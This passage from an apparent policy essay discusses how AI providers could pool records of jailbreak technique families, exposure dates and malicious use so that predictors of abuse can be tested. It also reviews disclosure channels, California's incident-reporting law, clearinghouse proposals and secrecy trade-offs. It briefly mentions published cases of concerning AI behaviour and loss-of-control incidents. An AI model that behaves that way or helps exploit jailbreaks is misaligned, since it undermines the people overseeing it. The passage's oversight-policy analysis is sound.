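Providers could record where each lead came from and do the calculation twice, with and without the matches that followed a tip. Suppose four of the seven matches followed a tip, and B would have found one of those four anyway. Leaving out all four gives 12 × 9 / 3 = 36, which is too high because it drops the one B would have found. Keeping all seven gives 22, which is too low. The true figure of 30 lies between them.

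Other links between the lists are harder to remove. Both providers read the same forums and notice the same famous techniques, which produces extra matches and makes the estimate too low. Some criminals use only one company's models, which reduces matches and makes the estimate too high, so the comparison should cover techniques that work on both companies' models in the same period. The total excludes techniques that neither provider has any chance of detecting, such as those used only on private copies of open-weight models.

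### What providers would have to record

Providers would need to keep four kinds of information in the same format to test a predictor on pooled cases.

| Record | What an entry holds | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered technique families | A number, a general description and the date of the first report | Match cases from different providers |
| Exposure dates | When the technique worked on each model version, and when the provider blocked it | Separate a quick fix from a lack of interest |
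| Confirmed malicious use | The number of accounts each month, and how the provider found them | Measure how many abused techniques a predictor catches |
| Unexploited flaws | Families for which the provider searched and found no abuse, with the method and dates of the search | Count false alarms and check calibration |

Companies' abuse reports cover some confirmed malicious use but include very little about unexploited flaws or how the company searched for abuse. Unexploited flaws are the easiest to leave out because companies don't write case studies about jailbreaks that nobody used. But a registry of only exploited flaws can't show that a predictor is bad, since a rule that flags every flaw as dangerous would catch all of them. The search details matter because "no abuse found" is weak evidence if the provider searched only for exact copies of one prompt.

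The registry would also need to record every forecast and the date it was made. Otherwise a forecaster could change old scores after learning the outcome, or submit only the successful forecasts.

### Reporting channels and laws in 2026

Bug bounty programmes produce dated reports of flaws, including many that criminals may never use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google relies on feedback forms inside its products, which have no field for the jailbreak method and don't confirm receipt. Bounty reports don't show whether anyone has used a flaw maliciously, so a provider would have to connect them to its own account investigations before a tester could use them to check an estimate.

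Frontier Model Forum members can share more sensitive information under a voluntary agreement signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the agreement, which covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part, and the Forum plans to bring in other developers. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. These include safety research and improving threat detection, so a joint test of a likelihood predictor might qualify. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements in members' safeguards, but outsiders can't check this because the exchange is confidential.

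California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A California Assembly analysis written before the bill became law gives the deadline as 15 days after the incident. The law sets a high bar for what companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It defines catastrophic risk in terms of 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in theft or damage, and most jailbreak abuse would fall far below that. New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

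From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on these incidents. Under the law, the information will be anonymised and aggregated, and the companies' own reports are exempt from public records requests (Counsel Stack). Readers won't learn which models were involved (CalMatters, 2025). The report may show whether serious incidents are becoming more common, but outsiders won't be able to match an incident to a technique family or to the days on which a model was exposed.

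A state office that receives named reports could compare them with forecasts the companies filed beforehand and publish only the results. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks and to let government bodies check companies' claims. It recommends that California settle several questions early, including how officials should sort incoming reports.

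Governor Gavin Newsom has also asked state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to widen mandatory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Such reports would be more useful for forecasting model misbehaviour than jailbreaks. OpenAI has already begun to publish some cases voluntarily. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes the company's new framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour, and six cases it found during training or evaluation. A forecaster would also need to know how many runs OpenAI searched to find them.

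Several proposals would put a neutral body between researchers and developers. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to run a standing process to collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. It also wants monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would instead set up an independent clearinghouse that accepts reports all year, notifies every affected developer at once, and gives them a limited time to respond before the researcher publishes. Longpre and colleagues have built part of the intake system. Their open-source tool, FLARE-AI, sends flaw reports directly into CERT/CC's process for coordinating disclosure, though developers' participation is voluntary.

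These proposals would improve the numbering of flaws and the dates of exposure, but they would do less to improve the record of malicious use. Researchers who report jailbreaks don't know who else has used them. For hosted models, only providers have that information, so a clearinghouse would need them to report monthly counts of malicious use for each numbered family of flaws, even when the count is zero.

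### Privacy, liability and help for attackers

Users don't expect a provider to pass their conversations to a registry, and the registry doesn't need them, because a tester can work with monthly counts of accounts in each technique family. Small counts can still reveal someone's identity, especially if a police investigation or news story makes it easy to guess who owned the only account in a category. Statistical offices often suppress such small counts, but here that would remove most of the rare events the test depends on. It would be better to give full counts to a few vetted researchers and publish totals for longer periods.

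Developers also have legal reasons to keep poor records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warn that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". The Frontier Model Forum says that companies will share less if sharing can expose them to penalties or trigger a duty to report. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, and making the sharing of near-misses and minor incidents voluntary.

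The Forum's members would benefit from a narrow duty to report, but their argument is serious, because a company that fears its records will be used against it will stop looking for abuse and then honestly report none. Lawmakers could prevent the counts a company submits from being used against it in court while keeping it liable for the harm itself. A regulator would still need a way to check whether the company had searched properly, for example by asking its investigators to find test accounts that an outside team had planted.

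The Forum's warning about vague definitions applies to voluntary records as much as to mandatory ones. If each company decides for itself what counts as an incident, the numbers won't be comparable. Before anyone pools the data, reviewers from two companies could measure how large that problem is by applying a shared definition of malicious use to the same sample of cases and comparing the results.

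The most serious objection is that a registry of working jailbreaks, especially ones that no criminal has used yet, would give attackers a list of techniques to try. This is a good reason not to publish the entries. A number and a general description are enough for matching, and the prompts can stay with the developers. There is precedent for withholding details temporarily, since CERT/CC has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988 and publishes its notes once fixes are available. That precedent doesn't cover open-weight models, because fixes don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Entries about dangerous techniques on those models might have to stay confidential indefinitely.

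Secrecy has its own risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's earlier argument that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market instead of reporting it if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels. Researchers who feel ignored may also publish their findings to force a fix, which would give attackers the full prompt rather than just a registry number.
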